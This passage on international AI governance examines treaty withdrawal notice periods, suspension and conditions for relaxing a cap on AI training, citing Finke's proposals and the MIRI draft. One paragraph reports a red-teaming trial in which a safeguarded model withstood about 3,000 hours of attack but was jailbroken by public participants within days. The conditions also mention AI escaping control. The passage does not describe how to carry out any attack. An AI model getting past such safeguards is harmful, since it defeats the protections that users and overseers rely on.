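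A notice period is meant to give other governments time to persuade a state to stay. This worked once, after North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Following talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal with one day left. Ten years later, it claimed that it had to wait only the one remaining day. Many members still do not recognise its exit, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A treaty should state that a country that cancels its notice must serve the full period if it later decides to leave.

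States can also use the notice period to prepare. Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had prohibited. Its preparations did not break the treaty, because the treaty did not ban research.

Some treaties delay withdrawal during war. If a member of the landmine ban is at war when its notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The 2017 nuclear ban has the same rule and requires a year's notice. Ukraine could not leave the landmine ban because it was at war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Russia had done much the same with New START. A treaty that makes withdrawal difficult should therefore specify whether members can suspend it, because they may otherwise use suspension to escape their obligations.

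New START ended by expiring, so neither party had to give a reason. It had a ten-year term and could be extended only once, for up to five years, which Russia and the United States did in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the treaty expired the following February with no successor.

The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, the longest of the treaties discussed here, and notice from one power ended the treaty for all five. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The other powers used the notice period partly to plan new battleships.

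A state may be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, all the parties can agree to let it leave, or the nature of the treaty may imply a right to withdraw. A state may also cite a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, although the conditions are strict. Finke thinks it might qualify if a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

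### When the limits should end

A state leaving a treaty is different from the parties ending it because it has succeeded. Finke looked at eight earlier cases, including START, the ABM Treaty and the ozone agreements, and found no criteria for ending a treaty on those grounds. Leaving out such criteria makes sense for a ban on biological weapons, since nobody expects to need them, but less so for a limit on AI, which most proposals would lift once people knew how to build advanced systems safely.

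Finke rates seven possible relaxation conditions on four qualities. Accuracy is how well the condition reflects the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Sovereignty is how free governments remain to follow their own judgement. Precedent is whether earlier treaties used something similar successfully.

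| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
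| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members write the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the reasons behind them are useful. A fixed date is easy to verify, but its arrival doesn't show that AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last year before it preparing to race. An absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety because larger models could be dangerous even if those under the cap might be harmless. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. If ending the limits required a joint project that included a certain country, that country could keep them in force by refusing to take part.

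Preparedness, meaning progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI, gets the only high rating for accuracy, but it is also the hardest condition to write down. Members could appoint a council of experts, but governments might disagree with the council about which dangers matter most. They could instead set a technical test, such as whether a model resists all attempts to make it produce harmful answers. In one trial that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its condition would have loosened the limits too soon.

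Finke recommends setting the conditions for relaxing limits on AI training later, because nobody can yet write good ones. The limits would begin at once and last five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. These would need the members' acceptance. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea of leaving some terms for later comes from the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, although that treaty began with a commitment to research and postponed the restrictions themselves.

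The plan gives both cautious and reluctant governments something, but its default of expiring after five years is risky. If an extension needs everyone's consent, one leading state that wants to resume training can let the cap lapse by refusing. A five-year term suits a treaty in which the leaders promise only to negotiate, because they lose out when it expires, but a cap on training requires the most from the leaders, so they benefit when it ends. It would be safer for the cap to continue until members agree on conditions, perhaps with a review every two years.

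### Four months' notice and a two-month training run

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The MIRI draft requires twelve months.

Finke's figure covers only the time an outsider would need to build a data centre, with no margin for delay. If the members took two months to notice the construction, the outsider could finish a two-month training run before the members were free to begin one.

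The figure works less well when the withdrawing state is a leading one, because it already has its data centres. The relevant time for such a state is the length of a training run. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, about 48,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in four months. A leading state with a larger site could finish within the notice period. The next table assumes a site with 100,000 H100s.

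| What the leaving state does | Under Finke's four months | Under the MIRI draft's twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a forbidden run on the day it gives notice | Finishes two months before it is free to leave | Finishes ten months before it is free to leave |
| Waits until the notice ends | Finishes six months after giving notice | Has no large clusters left to train on |

A longer notice period does not by itself stop the first kind of leaver and mainly delays the honest one. It can even be a disadvantage if members need to respond to an outsider, which is why Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if every country able to build frontier AI had joined.

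The difference in the second row comes from another rule in the MIRI draft, which requires a state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it leaves. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond anything they found in earlier treaties. A state leaving to build ASI would be unlikely to comply, and even one with innocent reasons would have to give up much of its computing industry. The rule would still give other members warning, because a refusal would be a breach while the state was still a member. The draft would keep a state exposed to Protective Actions after it left, but the Charter protects a former member as it does any other non-member.

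Leading states might accept a milder version. A withdrawing state would keep its chips but shut down its largest sites, with inspectors present, on the day it gave notice. The four-month notice period would start only when the inspectors confirmed that the sites were idle. If the state refused the shutdown or the inspections, penalties agreed in advance would begin within days. It could still start training once the notice period ended, but the other members would have those four months, plus the two months of the training run, to persuade it to stay or decide how to respond.
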